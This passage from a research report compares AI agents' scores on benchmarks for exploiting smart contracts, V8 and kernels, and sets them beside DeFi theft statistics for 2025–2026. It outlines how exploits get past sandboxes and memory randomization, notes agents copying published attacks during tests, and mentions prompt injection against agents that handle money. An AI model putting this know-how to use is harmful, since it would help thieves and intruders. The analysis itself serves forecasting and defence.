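Better models can't explain most of this improvement. Mythos Preview is clearly stronger than Opus 4.6, which probably accounts for the last contract or two in the May rerun, but Opus 4.5 was weaker than Opus 4.6 and still did well. The extra attempts don't explain much either. If the true success rate had been above about 3% per attempt, 110 straight failures would have been unlikely. At 3%, at least one of eight independent attempts would succeed about 20% of the time, far less than Opus 4.5's 65%.

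The tools and the starting money look more important. Peng, Wu and Zhou describe agents that read code for hours without settling on a plan, gave up after several failed transactions, or could not chain together the permissions, flash loans and other steps that a profitable attack needed. SCONE-bench makes some of this work easier by giving the agent a million coins, so that it hardly needs a flash loan, and a tool that finds the best route for selling whatever it steals. A1 also starts with large balances and has a library for trading tokens.

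*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, June 2026) is a useful comparison because it also tested Opus 4.6. The benchmark contains 541 past incidents from DeFiHackLabs and uses 200 of them for an exploit task. The agent is told which function is flawed and what kind of flaw it is, and has 30 minutes and a tool that runs each draft exploit and reports the profit. The score for each contract is the agent's profit as a share of the real thief's, capped at 100%. Opus 4.6 averaged 37.4%.

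The hints must have helped, but they can't be the whole reason, since in March Opus 4.6 found 13 flaws by itself and exploited none of them. Memory doesn't seem to be the main reason either. Opus 4.7's average was 44.9% on incidents before 2025 and 38.8% on later ones. (Huang, Jiang and colleagues describe the later group as being after every model's training cutoff. That is doubtful, because OpenZeppelin puts the cutoffs of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 in May and August 2025.)

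More direct evidence that tools matter comes from a company's test of its own product. Security Boulevard's *Purpose-Built AI Security Agent Detected 92% of DeFi Contracts Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the security firm Cecuro compared an ordinary coding agent with its own specialized one, both running on GPT-5.1. On 90 exploited contracts, the ordinary agent found 34% of the flaws and Cecuro's found 92%. Peng, Wu and Zhou saw differences of at most five percentage points when they moved a model from one general-purpose agent program to another. Specialized tools may therefore matter much more than the choice of general-purpose program.

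So the most likely explanation is that the agents in March could often see the flaw but lacked the tools to get money in and out. If so, the 110 failures are not very reassuring, because a thief needs to write a flash-loan routine and a selling tool only once and can then reuse them on every contract. He can also retry on a fork as often as he can afford, so SCONE-bench's eight attempts represent his situation better than a single attempt does.

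The 22 contracts may also have been harder than SCONE-bench's, and some runs may have hit technical problems. Running Opus 4.6 on the same 22 contracts with SCONE-bench's tools and starting money would do much to settle the question. Cheng and colleagues have published the test software, which should make this test easier to run.

Scores from single runs on small sets of tasks are noisy. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3-Codex scored about 72% on EVMbench's exploit tasks. Peng, Wu and Zhou ran the same model with the same agent program on the same tasks and got between 41% and 50%, depending on how much reasoning they allowed.

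### Patching, cheaper models and copied answers

AI agents were worse at defending contracts than at attacking them on CyberChainBench. GPT-5.5 had the best exploit score, 43.7%, at a cost of $2.39 per contract. It correctly named both the type of flaw and the vulnerable function in 37.5% of cases, and it repaired only 23.4% of the 94 contracts in the patching task. A repair had to stop the original attack and still allow genuine transactions from the contract's history. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked 98.9% of the attacks, but mostly by breaking the contracts, and only 1.1% of its repairs also left normal use intact.

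Those 94 contracts were also the favourable cases, because they all used proxies, which in principle let their owners install a repair. Nobody could change most of the other 447 once they were deployed, so even a perfect repair could not have been installed.

The best recent evidence on cheaper models comes from *Beyond Copying* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which tested six models on its own benchmark, ReCast, published in October 2026. One of them, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, came out in September and exploited 65.2% of the tasks at an average cost of $0.21 per task, including failures. It patched 62.3% and correctly reported 46.6%. None of the six came from Anthropic or OpenAI, so the strongest available models might do better.

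ReCast alters contracts so that AI agents can't succeed by repeating attacks they remember. It rebuilds 203 public cases on a local blockchain and changes what an attacker has to do before reaching the flaw. For example, the attacker might first have to register or open a withdrawal period. The flaw stays the same, but the original attack no longer works. For each altered contract, a program checks that a modified attack still succeeds and that normal use still works.

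Altering the contracts did not sharply reduce the models' success, which suggests that they were not only replaying attacks they remembered. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash exploited 59.0% of the unaltered contracts and 68.9% of those with two changes, and three of the other five models also improved, though the differences are small enough to be chance. The agents had internet access, and some looked up old answers. On the altered exploit tasks, they copied a published attack in 55 sessions and succeeded in 31 of those, sometimes after revising the attack.

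ReCast mostly tests whether agents can adapt known attacks, which is still easier than discovering a new kind of flaw. But many DeFi thieves might not need to do more than that, because projects often copy each other's code. At $0.21 each, 1,000 attempts cost $210, compared with $3,000 in Gervais and Zhou's model. The $210 figure is probably somewhat low for real searches, since every ReCast task contains a flaw and searching a sound contract could take longer.

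However, a thief may not be able to use the strongest model. CyberChainBench's main tests switched off safety filters where the models' developers allowed it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 says that Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain cybersecurity tasks. The performance of cheap models from other developers is therefore more relevant to forecasting thefts than a restricted model's record score.

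### What the dollar totals show

Xiao and colleagues prefer to measure attacks by dollars taken rather than by success rate, because attackers care about money and because a success rate misses differences in how well agents use a flaw. On a contract called FPC, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 both found the flaw and would count equally as successes. But GPT-5 took $1.12 million, while Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million by draining every pool of money that the flaw exposed.

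But a few rich contracts dominate the dollar totals. FPC and one other contract, WebKeyDAO, account for 92% of the $4.6 million in the 2025 set. The other 17 account for about $370,000, or roughly $22,000 each. Opus 4.5's own total was $3.7 million, and missing FPC would have reduced it to about $200,000 while lowering its success count only from 13 to 12. Similarly, $8.59 million of the $9.33 million that A1 took, also 92%, came from a single contract, Uranium.

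Xiao and colleagues found that proceeds hardly depend on a contract's complexity. Across 48 contracts exploited in 2025, the correlations between proceeds and measures such as code length and the number of functions were between −0.02 and −0.10. Complexity isn't quite the same as difficulty, since a short program can contain a subtle flaw. Still, the result suggests that a model's dollar score depends heavily on which contracts happen to hold a lot of money.

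This can even change the ranking of models. On CyberChainBench, GPT-5.4 averaged 43.3% of the real thieves' profit and took $25.3 million in total. GLM-5.1, a cheaper model, averaged only 24.9% but took $35.0 million, because the contracts it managed to exploit happened to involve more money. Across the whole benchmark, the median theft was $49,000 and the mean was $2.1 million, and one theft of $513 million made up nearly half the total.

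The doubling times have the same problem. Over about a year, the share of post-cutoff contracts that models could exploit rose from 2% to 56% (28-fold), while the revenue rose from $5,000 to $4.6 million (920-fold). Most of the difference comes from the size of the contracts that the newer models exploited. The revenue trend also cannot be extended very far. If revenue kept doubling every 0.7 months, Mythos Preview's $35 million would become about $5 trillion within a year, while Gervais and Zhou put the total value held in DeFi at $111 billion.

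*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) values 40 flaws in ordinary software at the rewards companies paid to the people who reported them, which ranged from $10 to $30,485. A thief might have made far more than the reward, or nothing, so adding these figures to SCONE-bench's totals, or comparing growth rates between the two, would not mean much.

For forecasting, the share of fresh flaws that an agent can exploit at a fixed cost is a better measure than the amount of money it steals. This share depends less on how much money particular contracts hold, and researchers can also measure it for a browser or a kernel. Progress is still large by this measure. In SCONE-bench's tests on fresh contracts, the best models went from almost no successes to 13 of 20 in about a year, and to 12 of 12 six months later. The amount of money in the contracts can't explain that improvement, though the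 samples are small and the agents had a lot of help.

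## Experiments in which AI agents attack ordinary software

An attacker who finds a flaw in a smart contract can often make money from it with a few function calls. A similar flaw in a browser or a kernel usually only lets the attacker crash the program. Programmers write most of this software in C and C++, where a mistake can make the program read or overwrite the wrong part of its memory and crash. The crash may be a nuisance to the victim, but it doesn't let the attacker read a file or install anything.

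To do more than trigger a memory error, an attacker has to control it so that it reads or changes memory of his choosing, and then use that access to run his own instructions. Memory randomization makes this harder by moving the program's code and data to new addresses each time it starts, so he must first get the program to leak those addresses. A sandbox limits what he can reach from the part he controls. V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome, has a sandbox around the memory that holds a page's objects, and Chrome puts another around the process that runs the page. Smart contracts have no counterpart to memory randomization, because all the computers on a blockchain must get the same result from the same call.

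### ExploitBench

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measures how far agents get against these defences, using 41 patched flaws in V8. The agent receives the source code, a short description and the patch, so it doesn't have to find the flaw. It has 300 turns, each with one round of reasoning and one use of a tool. A program checks its drafts for 16 capabilities, grouped into five stages. For three of the models, the table shows how many of the 41 flaws the model reached each stage on in at least one of three runs.

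| Stage | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the flawed code | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 |
| Gained some control inside V8's sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 |
| Got past the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| Ran code of its own choosing | 18 | 0 | 0 |

None of the other six models got past the sandbox in these runs. More turns probably wouldn't have helped them much, because many runs stalled with plenty of turns left.

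In a second set of runs, the test program urged agents to keep going when they got stuck or stopped early. Mythos Preview then achieved full code execution on 16 flaws, and Cheng and colleagues report 21 for the two sets combined. GPT-5.5 was a partial exception to the other models' failure, because it fully exploited one flaw when it ran in Codex, OpenAI's own agent program. Cheng and colleagues report a best result of two flaws for any other model, also with a proprietary program.

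Mythos Preview's runs cost $204 on average, so three runs on each of 41 flaws cost about $25,000, or $1,400 for each flaw it fully exploited. That is hundreds of times the cost of an attempt on a contract, but well below the $10,000 that Google offers the first researcher to submit a working exploit for one of these flaws.

The flaws were public, so the models may have memorized some of the published exploits. Lee and Brumley changed the memory layout between checks, which defeated 429 drafts that relied on fixed addresses, but a model could still have memorized a technique. At least one of Mythos Preview's exploits seems to be new. It worked almost every time, while the published exploits for the same flaw worked only some of the time, and it used a plan that Lee had once discussed with the person who wrote an earlier exploit and dismissed as too complex.

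An attacker who completes the last stage still has work to do. Lee and Brumley didn't test whether an exploit would work on an unknown version of V8, evade security software, or maintain access to the machine afterwards. In a browser, full control of V8 roughly amounts to control of one tab.

### ExploitGym

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested a much wider range of software. Of its 898 flaws, 520 come from open-source projects such as FFmpeg and OpenSSL, 185 from V8 and 193 from the Linux kernel. The agent receives an input that triggers the flaw and has two hours to turn it into an exploit that reads a protected secret. Wang and colleagues switched the standard defences off for the main test, then repeated the successful tasks with them on.

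| Model | Open-source projects | V8 | Linux kernel | Total | Total with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 54 | 3 |
| Opus 4.6 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 15 | 0 |

The defences stopped 71% of Mythos Preview's successes and all of Opus 4.6's. With randomization and the sandboxes off, GPT-5.4 started from a five-line program that crashed only a developers' test version of V8 and achieved full code execution. The attack failed when those defences were turned back on.

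These totals understate the models' abilities in some ways. Nobody knows how many of the 898 flaws an attacker could exploit. The benchmark's developers estimated 60–70% with defences off, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which would put Mythos Preview's success rate at about 27% of the exploitable flaws. The totals also leave out exploits that used a different flaw from the one supplied, though a real attacker wouldn't care which flaw he used. Mythos Preview obtained the secret another 69 times that way, and GPT-5.5 another 90.

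Kernels were the hardest targets. Many processes share a kernel's memory, so an attacker has trouble predicting which objects will be next to each other. Many kernel flaws depend on timing that the attacker can't fully control, and an exploit for one version may fail on another. After a crash, the attacker gets little information about what went wrong. Someone attacking a smart contract, by contrast, can rehearse on an exact copy of the blockchain.

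With defences on, Mythos Preview exploited 44% of the V8 flaws in ExploitBench but only 17 of 185 (9%) in ExploitGym. ExploitBench (Lee and Brumley) used flaws that were known or strongly suspected to be exploitable, supplied the patch and allowed three runs. ExploitGym (Wang and colleagues) included many crashes found by automated testing, withheld the patch and allowed one attempt. Whether a model "can exploit V8" therefore depends on the test, which matters when comparing the dates at which models gained that ability.

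### Searching for unknown flaws

Both benchmarks start from a known flaw. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) also had the model look for zero-days. They gave it a program's source code in an isolated environment and asked it to find a vulnerability. Each agent started on a different file so that the agents wouldn't all report the same vulnerability.

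A thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. One was a 27-year-old flaw that let a stranger crash any OpenBSD machine that answered ordinary internet connections. The earlier assumption that a thorough search of a browser costs $50,000 therefore looks about right, and cheaper models could still make a real difference to attackers of ordinary software.

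Some of the flaws were much easier to find than to exploit. Mythos Preview found one in FFmpeg that automated testing and human reviewers had missed for 16 years, but Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to exploit. It found another in the software that keeps cloud customers' virtual machines apart, but failed to produce a working exploit. It did exploit other flaws. It combined four to break out of both a browser's sandbox and the operating system's, and wrote an exploit that gave a stranger full control of a FreeBSD file server.

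The clearest comparison of Mythos Preview with an older model, Opus 4.6, tested whether each could exploit flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 and got partway on 29 more. The test left out Firefox's process sandbox, according to Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1, so the exploits were not complete attacks on the browser.

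Anthropic was testing its own model, and Carlini and colleagues withheld most details because over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found a clear advance in writing exploits, but it was less sure that the model was better at finding flaws. Anthropic and its partners had spent far more on searching than before, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money.

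### Networks and industrial systems

An attacker who gets into one machine usually has to cross a network to reach anything valuable. Crossing the network is part of the conversion cost k in the economic model, and agents are getting better at it too. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated attack on a company network that takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

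The institute, a British government body, also has a simulation of an industrial site called "Cooling Tower". Mythos Preview failed it in April, but it got stuck on the ordinary computers, so the attempts did not properly test whether it could handle the industrial equipment. A month later, a newer version completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and the company network in six (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

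Neither simulation had anyone defending it, and the agent was not penalized for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside. Many hospitals and waterworks might have such networks.

### GPT-6, Mythos 5 and closed-source software

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench in September 2026. On ExploitGym it scored 42.4%, compared with 30.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI worried that the model had learned about the older flaws in ExploitBench during training, so it built another test from 20 V8 flaws disclosed between June and August. Astra scored 39.0% on that test, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The newer flaws may also have been harder, but the drop from 100% is a good reason not to rely on the original score.

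OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra found two zero-days in V8 during this test and used them in an exploit. In a separate assessment led by experts, Astra built a complete attack on a hardened browser. The attack ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web page file.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security testing company Irregular, reports more mixed results. Irregular gave Astra 226 objectives on current software and hardware, without planting any flaws. Astra met 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol met 34, but neither met any in the hardest group, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's browser result. The two companies may have meant different things by "hardened", or OpenAI's experts may have set the model up better.

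Anthropic's more recent models also improved mainly at exploitation. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 achieved full code execution in 222 of 410 ExploitBench runs and wrote working exploits in 245 of 250 Firefox trials. On a set of fully patched open-source programs, Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 both found some flaw in about 79% of trials, but Mythos 5.1 took full control of 17 targets and Opus 5 only four. Anthropic didn't report separate cyber scores for Fable 5.1, whose safeguards pass flagged requests to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November and says it is even better at finding flaws (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

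It is harder to judge how well agents attack closed-source software, because ExploitBench, ExploitGym and Carlini and colleagues' main searches all gave the agent source code. Agents have succeeded without it in a few cases. Irregular describes how Astra reverse-engineered parts of an up-to-date mobile device and found a flaw that let an app change or delete text messages without permission. Anthropic's safeguards block searches for flaws in compiled programs because Anthropic considers attackers more likely than defenders to lack the source. These cases show that hiding the source doesn't stop a strong agent, but not how much it slows one down.

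### Which skills carry over

Attacks on smart contracts and on V8 both require an agent to read unfamiliar code, guess what might break, test the guess and keep going after failures. Both can also require it to combine several small steps into one attack. An agent that improves at any of these skills should get better at both kinds of attack.

The rest of the work is quite different. To steal from a contract, the agent has to understand who may call which function, how a large trade moves a price, and where to sell what it takes. To exploit V8, where knowing how to use a flash loan doesn't help, it has to work out how the engine rearranges a program to make it faster, where objects end up in memory, and how to get past defences designed to hide their locations.

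CyberChainBench tells the agent where a contract's flaw is, and ExploitGym supplies an input that triggers a program's flaw, so both mostly test the ability to write an exploit. Comparing the same models' scores on the two benchmarks gives a rough idea of how much of that ability carries over from smart contracts to ordinary software.

| Model | CyberChainBench: average share of the real thief's profit | ExploitGym: successes out of 898 |
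|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 24.9% | 4 |
| Opus 4.6 | 37.4% | 15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43.3% | 54 |
| GPT-5.5 | 43.7% | 120 |

The models rank in the same order in both columns, which suggests some shared skill. But GPT-5.5 was hardly better than GPT-5.4 on contracts and more than twice as successful on ordinary software, an improvement that the contract scores alone would not have shown. Four models are too few for firm conclusions, and the 30-minute limit on CyberChainBench may have lowered the stronger models' scores.

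### An interval of about five months

By November 2025, models could exploit more than half of the recent contracts in SCONE-bench. About five months later, in April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first model to produce full V8 exploits reliably. Contracts came first, as the leading-indicator claim predicts.

The evidence that models could exploit smart contracts before browsers is stronger than the evidence for how long the gap lasted. Opus 4.5 exploited 13 of 20 recent contracts, whereas Opus 4.6, a newer model, almost never managed a Firefox exploit. In the May 2026 tests, Opus 4.7 exploited a contract that no other model except Mythos Preview could, but it never got full code execution in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, with the defences on. So a model can be good at exploiting contracts and still be poor at attacking browsers.

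The length depends heavily on which results count as thresholds, and reasonable alternatives give very different answers:

- Gervais and Zhou's agent had already exploited 26 of 36 contracts by mid-2025. If possible memory of those thefts doesn't matter, the interval is about nine months.
- In March 2026, Peng, Wu and Zhou's agents failed in all 110 attempts on fresh contracts, with little money and few special tools. By that test, contracts had no lead at all a month before Mythos Preview.
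- If V8 exploits must also work on more than half of a set of fresh flaws, GPT-6 Astra still hadn't got there in September 2026, which makes the interval more than nine months.

Each task was also harder than the other in some ways. The SCONE-bench agent had to find the contract's flaw itself, while the ExploitBench agent received the patch. But the ExploitBench agent faced V8's defences with only three attempts, while the SCONE-bench agent had eight attempts and received a million coins. Nobody knows how many months to add or subtract for these differences.

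A single jump in general ability may also explain much of the timing. Carlini and colleagues say Anthropic didn't train Mythos Preview specifically to write exploits, and that its ability to do so came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. Epoch AI combined about 15 cyber benchmarks, including SCONE-bench, and put the model about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a range of three to 13 months. If progress had stayed on that trend, a model this good would have arrived around November 2026, and the interval would have been about a year.

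A leading indicator needs a stable interval as well as a shared cause, and one pair of dates can't show that the interval is stable. The AI Security Institute estimated in November 2025 that AI cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, then revised this to 4.7 months by February, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the revised trend. If abilities double faster, AI agents cross the same gap in difficulty sooner, so the next interval could be much shorter than five months.

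If general ability drives both kinds of attack, tests of general coding might give browser makers as much warning as tests on contracts do. The contract tests may no longer provide much warning, because Mythos Preview has already exploited every contract in the latest SCONE-bench set. ExploitGym still has many flaws that no model has exploited.

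## The record of attacks on DeFi in 2025 and 2026

By late 2025, AI agents could exploit most fresh contracts in a simulator. Thefts from real contracts became more common in 2026, as we would expect if thieves had similar agents. zkSecurity's *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap* reports that PeckShield, a blockchain security firm, counted 16 hacks in January, 15 in February, 20 in March, about 40 in each of the next three months and 50 in August. PeckShield's count reached 56 in October, according to InternetUA's *Збитки від хакерських атак у жовтні сягнули $6,48 млрд* (2026), and 64 in November, four times January's.

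Losses followed no such trend. They halved between July and August, to $136 million, then rose to $766 million in September and $6.48 billion in October before dropping to $269 million in November. Almost all of October's total came from one theft at Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange that holds its customers' money. Nearly half of November's came from an attack on Crédit Mutuel Arkéa, a French bank. iFynx's *Crypto Hacks in November 2026* (2026) explains that the attack involved fraudulent transfers from the bank's own account, and that the money was converted into cryptocurrency only afterwards.

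Most of the other November thefts were much smaller. Based on the amounts in CoinLab's *PeckShield* (2026), the ten largest took about $248 million, and the other 54 averaged roughly $390,000. October's largest incident was outside DeFi, but a forecaster who watched only the dollar totals would have concluded that DeFi became far more dangerous that month.

### Why the totals differ

Counts for the first half of 2026 differ almost fourfold, largely because the firms count different things. CertiK (2026), a security firm, has the highest count, which includes phishing (tricking people into giving up access to their money). QuillAudits has the lowest, which covers only DeFi hacks, according to The Block's *Crypto hacks hit record high in H1 2026* (2026). Three other counts fall in between, from TRM Labs' *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High* (2026), the security firm Blockaid (reported by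 Unchained, 2026), and Sypalo and Syrotin's *Crypto Hacks H1 2026* (2026).

| Count | Incidents, first half of 2026 | Losses | Earlier count by the same firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CertiK | 344 | $1.31 billion | |
| Sypalo and Syrotin | 224 | $1.32 billion | 119 in the first half of 2025 |
| Blockaid | 212 | $1.1 billion | About 62 in all of 2025 |
| TRM Labs | 207 | $972 million | 83 in the first half of 2025 |
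| QuillAudits (DeFi only) | 87 | $935 million | |

Estimates of cryptocurrency stolen in 2025 depend mainly on whether they include thefts from exchanges. Chainalysis, a blockchain analytics company, put the total at more than $3.4 billion and attributed about 59% of it to North Korea (Garcia, 2025). The security firm SlowMist counted $2.9 billion in losses from about 200 incidents (Toti, 2025). *The Ecosystem Vulnerability Scoreboard*, from the bug bounty company Immunefi, puts losses at $680 million. It counts losses from DeFi services, so it excludes the year's largest theft, of about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit.

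The price-tracking site CoinGecko, which includes exchanges in its count, recorded $3.63 billion in losses from 245 incidents between January 2025 and July 2026, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Bitcoin and Crypto Security Losses Hit $3.63 Billion* (2026). CertiK counted about 100 more incidents than that in six months.

The data site DefiLlama keeps one running total for all cryptocurrency thefts and another for those in DeFi. On 29 October, before it had added the Binance theft, DefiLlama's *Crypto Hacks* (2026) listed $21.2 billion in thefts, of which $9.29 billion was in DeFi. A month later, the totals were $27.7 billion and $9.35 billion (DefiLlama, 2026). Less than 1% of the increase was in DeFi.

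By then, DefiLlama had counted $8.84 billion in 372 incidents for 2026. Immunefi also counted $8.84 billion, in 377 incidents from January to November, and attributes $7.3 billion of that to breaches of infrastructure and keys. Binance probably accounts for most of the $7.3 billion.

Immunefi's figures for the first half of the year, reported in The Block's *Crypto hack losses fall below $1 billion in H1 2026* (2026), are identical to TRM's, including the count of 207 incidents. Such close agreement may mean that trackers use the same records. When trackers work separately, their figures can differ widely, even for a single month. Immunefi put July's losses at $110 million, according to The Block's *Crypto lost $110 million to hacks in July* (2026), while PeckShield's August figures imply about $269 million for July.

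### Contract flaws, stolen keys and KelpDAO

Most thefts in early 2026 exploited flaws in contracts, but other kinds of attack took most of the money. TRM Labs counted 207 incidents, of which 125 were contract exploits. Attacks on the keys, staff and computer systems that control the money made up about 15% of incidents but 76% of losses. CertiK attributes 204 of its 344 incidents to flaws in code, and these caused $151.6 million in losses, or 12% of the total. So even if AI agents had found all of those flaws, those thefts would account for about an eighth of the money stolen.

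The largest theft of the half-year took about $292 million from the DeFi service KelpDAO in April. The thieves attacked its bridge, a service for moving assets between blockchains, and did not exploit a contract flaw in this sense. A bridge contract can't directly check what happens on another blockchain, so it releases tokens when it receives an approved message that someone has deposited matching ones there. If an attacker gains control of the systems that produce or approve those messages, the contract may release tokens to the attacker while working as its programmers intended.

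TRM Labs links the theft to North Korea and classifies it as an infrastructure compromise. Hacken's *Q2 2026 Security & Compliance Report* (2026) says that a conventional code audit would not have caught it, and an AI agent that read only the contracts would probably have missed it too. AI may have helped the thieves in other ways, such as by writing convincing messages to employees, but that would not be evidence about whether AI can search code for flaws cheaply.

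The thieves also failed to keep all of the money. Sypalo and Syrotin describe how the Security Council of Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, temporarily changed one of the network's core contracts so that the council could act as if it controlled the thief's address. The council moved $71 million out of the thief's reach, then changed the contract back. A DeFi thief's payout is therefore less final than it seems, at least on networks where somebody has this power and uses it quickly.

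Classifying KelpDAO differently can change a firm's results more than adding a hundred ordinary thefts. Sypalo and Syrotin attribute $529 million to contract exploits, more than three times CertiK's figure. They record $271 million for April's other giant theft, from the trading service Drift. Their other categories are too small to include both thefts, so they must have counted at least one as a contract exploit. If it was KelpDAO, the rest of the category totals about $237 million.

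CoinGecko's report attributes only about 11% of incidents to contract flaws, but that figure covers only flaws in audited code. About 40% of the robbed platforms had never had an audit, and others had added code after theirs. The figure can therefore be consistent with the finding that most incidents are contract exploits.

June 2026 had no theft on the scale of KelpDAO, so it gives a better idea of an ordinary month. Quantstamp's *June Security Beat* lists 32 incidents and $75.3 million in losses, using DefiLlama's data. Two thefts of keys or credentials caused $34.4 million of the losses. Twenty incidents involving contract code, faulty rules or manipulated prices caused $19.3 million, about a quarter of the total. Attacks on bridges caused most of the rest.

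### Evidence that thieves use AI

Security firms have seen attacks that appear automated. In DL News' *Crypto hackers armed with AI stand to make millions of dollars*, Stephen Ajayi of Hacken describes identical exploit attempts on many contracts at once, and attackers who probe thousands of contracts within minutes. He calls the pattern "consistent with scripted or agent-driven reconnaissance". A person could not do this by hand, but the attackers may not have used AI. An ordinary script can send the same transaction to a thousand addresses, and thieves used scripts long before language models were available.

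The age of the exploited code is better evidence. CertiK found that 73 of the code flaws exploited in the first half of 2026 had been on a blockchain for at least a year, compared with 45 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate more than tripled, according to Cointelegraph's *Fears of AI-driven DeFi hack epidemic overstated for now* (2026). Cheap scanning should have this effect, because it makes old contracts that nobody had read closely worth searching.

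However, the 73 old flaws were only 36% of the 204 that CertiK counted. If exploits of new code also tripled, attackers didn't shift toward old code, and the finding is just another sign that thefts became more common. To know whether they did shift, we would need the share of flaws exploited in 2025 that were at least a year old.

Confirmed cases of attackers using AI are rare. The blockchain records every transaction in a theft, but not how the thief found the flaw or who wrote the exploit. Natalie Newson, an investigator at CertiK, told Cointelegraph that AI use can be difficult to prove, so she looks for changes in attackers' behaviour. Gabi Urrutia of the security firm Halborn thought AI had probably helped with the $26 million theft from Truebit, whose old contract had a pricing flaw, but DL News reported that nobody had confirmed AI's involvement.

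Some labels make the evidence look stronger than it is. OECD's *AI-Driven Attacks Cause Massive Losses in DeFi Sector*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, links more than $1.1 billion in losses to attackers with AI tools. An AI wrote both the summary and the reasons for the label from press coverage, which included warnings from security experts, so the entry is not a separate investigation.

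"AI-related exploit" can also mean that the victim was an AI. Blockaid described the $216,000 theft from a service called Bankr as the first such exploit, and predicted more because people were deploying more AI agents that handle money. Its main concern was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent reads. A rise in those cases wouldn't show that AI agents were finding flaws in smart contracts.

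The people making these claims often have a commercial interest in them. zkSecurity, which offers an AI auditing tool, says that attackers are adapting faster than most defenders. Haseeb Qureshi, a managing partner at the investment firm Dragonfly, told Cointelegraph's readers that fears of a DeFi "hackpocalypse" were a false alarm. He argued that monthly losses and the median theft had both fallen, which is true on several counts but is weak evidence of how often agents succeed.

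### Prices, new contracts, counting and copying

Thefts increased while asset prices fell, so the increase doesn't seem to be a result of rising prices, which would make more contracts worth robbing without any change in technology. PeckShield's monthly count rose from 50 in August to 64 in November. InternetUA values 4,000 bitcoin stolen in September at about $320 million, or $80,000 each, and CoinLab listed bitcoin at about $61,000 in early December.

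DeFi also held less money to steal. DefiLlama (2026) put the total at $74 billion in July, while DL News had reported $130 billion earlier in the year. The two figures may not cover quite the same services, but it is hard to see how prices could have caused the increase.

TRM attributes the rise to the growing number of contracts to attack. This must explain some of it, since developers deployed 9.4 million contracts in about six months on the one blockchain that Xiao and colleagues scanned. It doesn't easily explain the doubling of PeckShield's count between March and April, or the attacks on old code. The number of contracts at least a year old also grows, but it would have had to triple in about a year to explain CertiK's figures by itself.

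Better counting is a more serious problem. Blockaid's 212 incidents were 3.4 times its count for all of 2025, which implies about 62 that year, but TRM recorded 83 in the first half alone. Blockaid must have missed many thefts in 2025 or used stricter rules, so some of its increase isn't real.

Sypalo and Syrotin found that thefts became public after an average of 17.7 hours in 2026, down from 37.2. They could not classify the victims in 57 of their 224 incidents, which they take as a sign that many were small or poorly documented projects. Trackers with better tools would find more thefts from such projects.

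But better counting probably can't explain everything. Sypalo and Syrotin's count still rose by 88% from a year earlier, and TRM's by 149%. TRM recorded 84 incidents in the first quarter of 2026, as many as in the whole first half of 2025, and 123 in the second. Before that, the number of thefts had been fairly stable for years. Crowdfund Insider's *Immunefi Study Finds Largest Hacks Increase in Value* (2026) gives Immunefi's yearly counts as 71, 66, 97, 94 and 97 for 2021 to 2025. (Those numbers shouldn't be set beside the 207 that Immunefi reported for early 2026, because the older series evidently used a narrower definition. TRM found 83 hacks in half of 2025.)

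A simple check would be to count only thefts above a fixed size, say $1 million. Trackers were unlikely to miss many of those even in 2025, so if their number also doubled, better counting couldn't be the main cause of the increase.

Copying known attacks is the hardest explanation to separate from AI, because thieves can use language models to make copying easier. Once someone has robbed a contract, anyone can study the transaction and look for other contracts with the same code, which would produce the identical probes that Ajayi saw. In the ReCast tests, a cheap model could adapt known attacks to altered contracts for about 21 cents a try.

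TRM reports that attacks in 2026 increasingly combined several manipulations instead of relying on a single flaw. If that is right, copying alone is less likely to explain the new thefts, although a thief can copy a complicated attack too. Researchers could look for groups of victims that share code. If most of the new thefts belonged to such groups and came soon after a first, well-publicized attack, copying would be enough to explain them.

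### Whether cheaper scanning predicts smaller thefts

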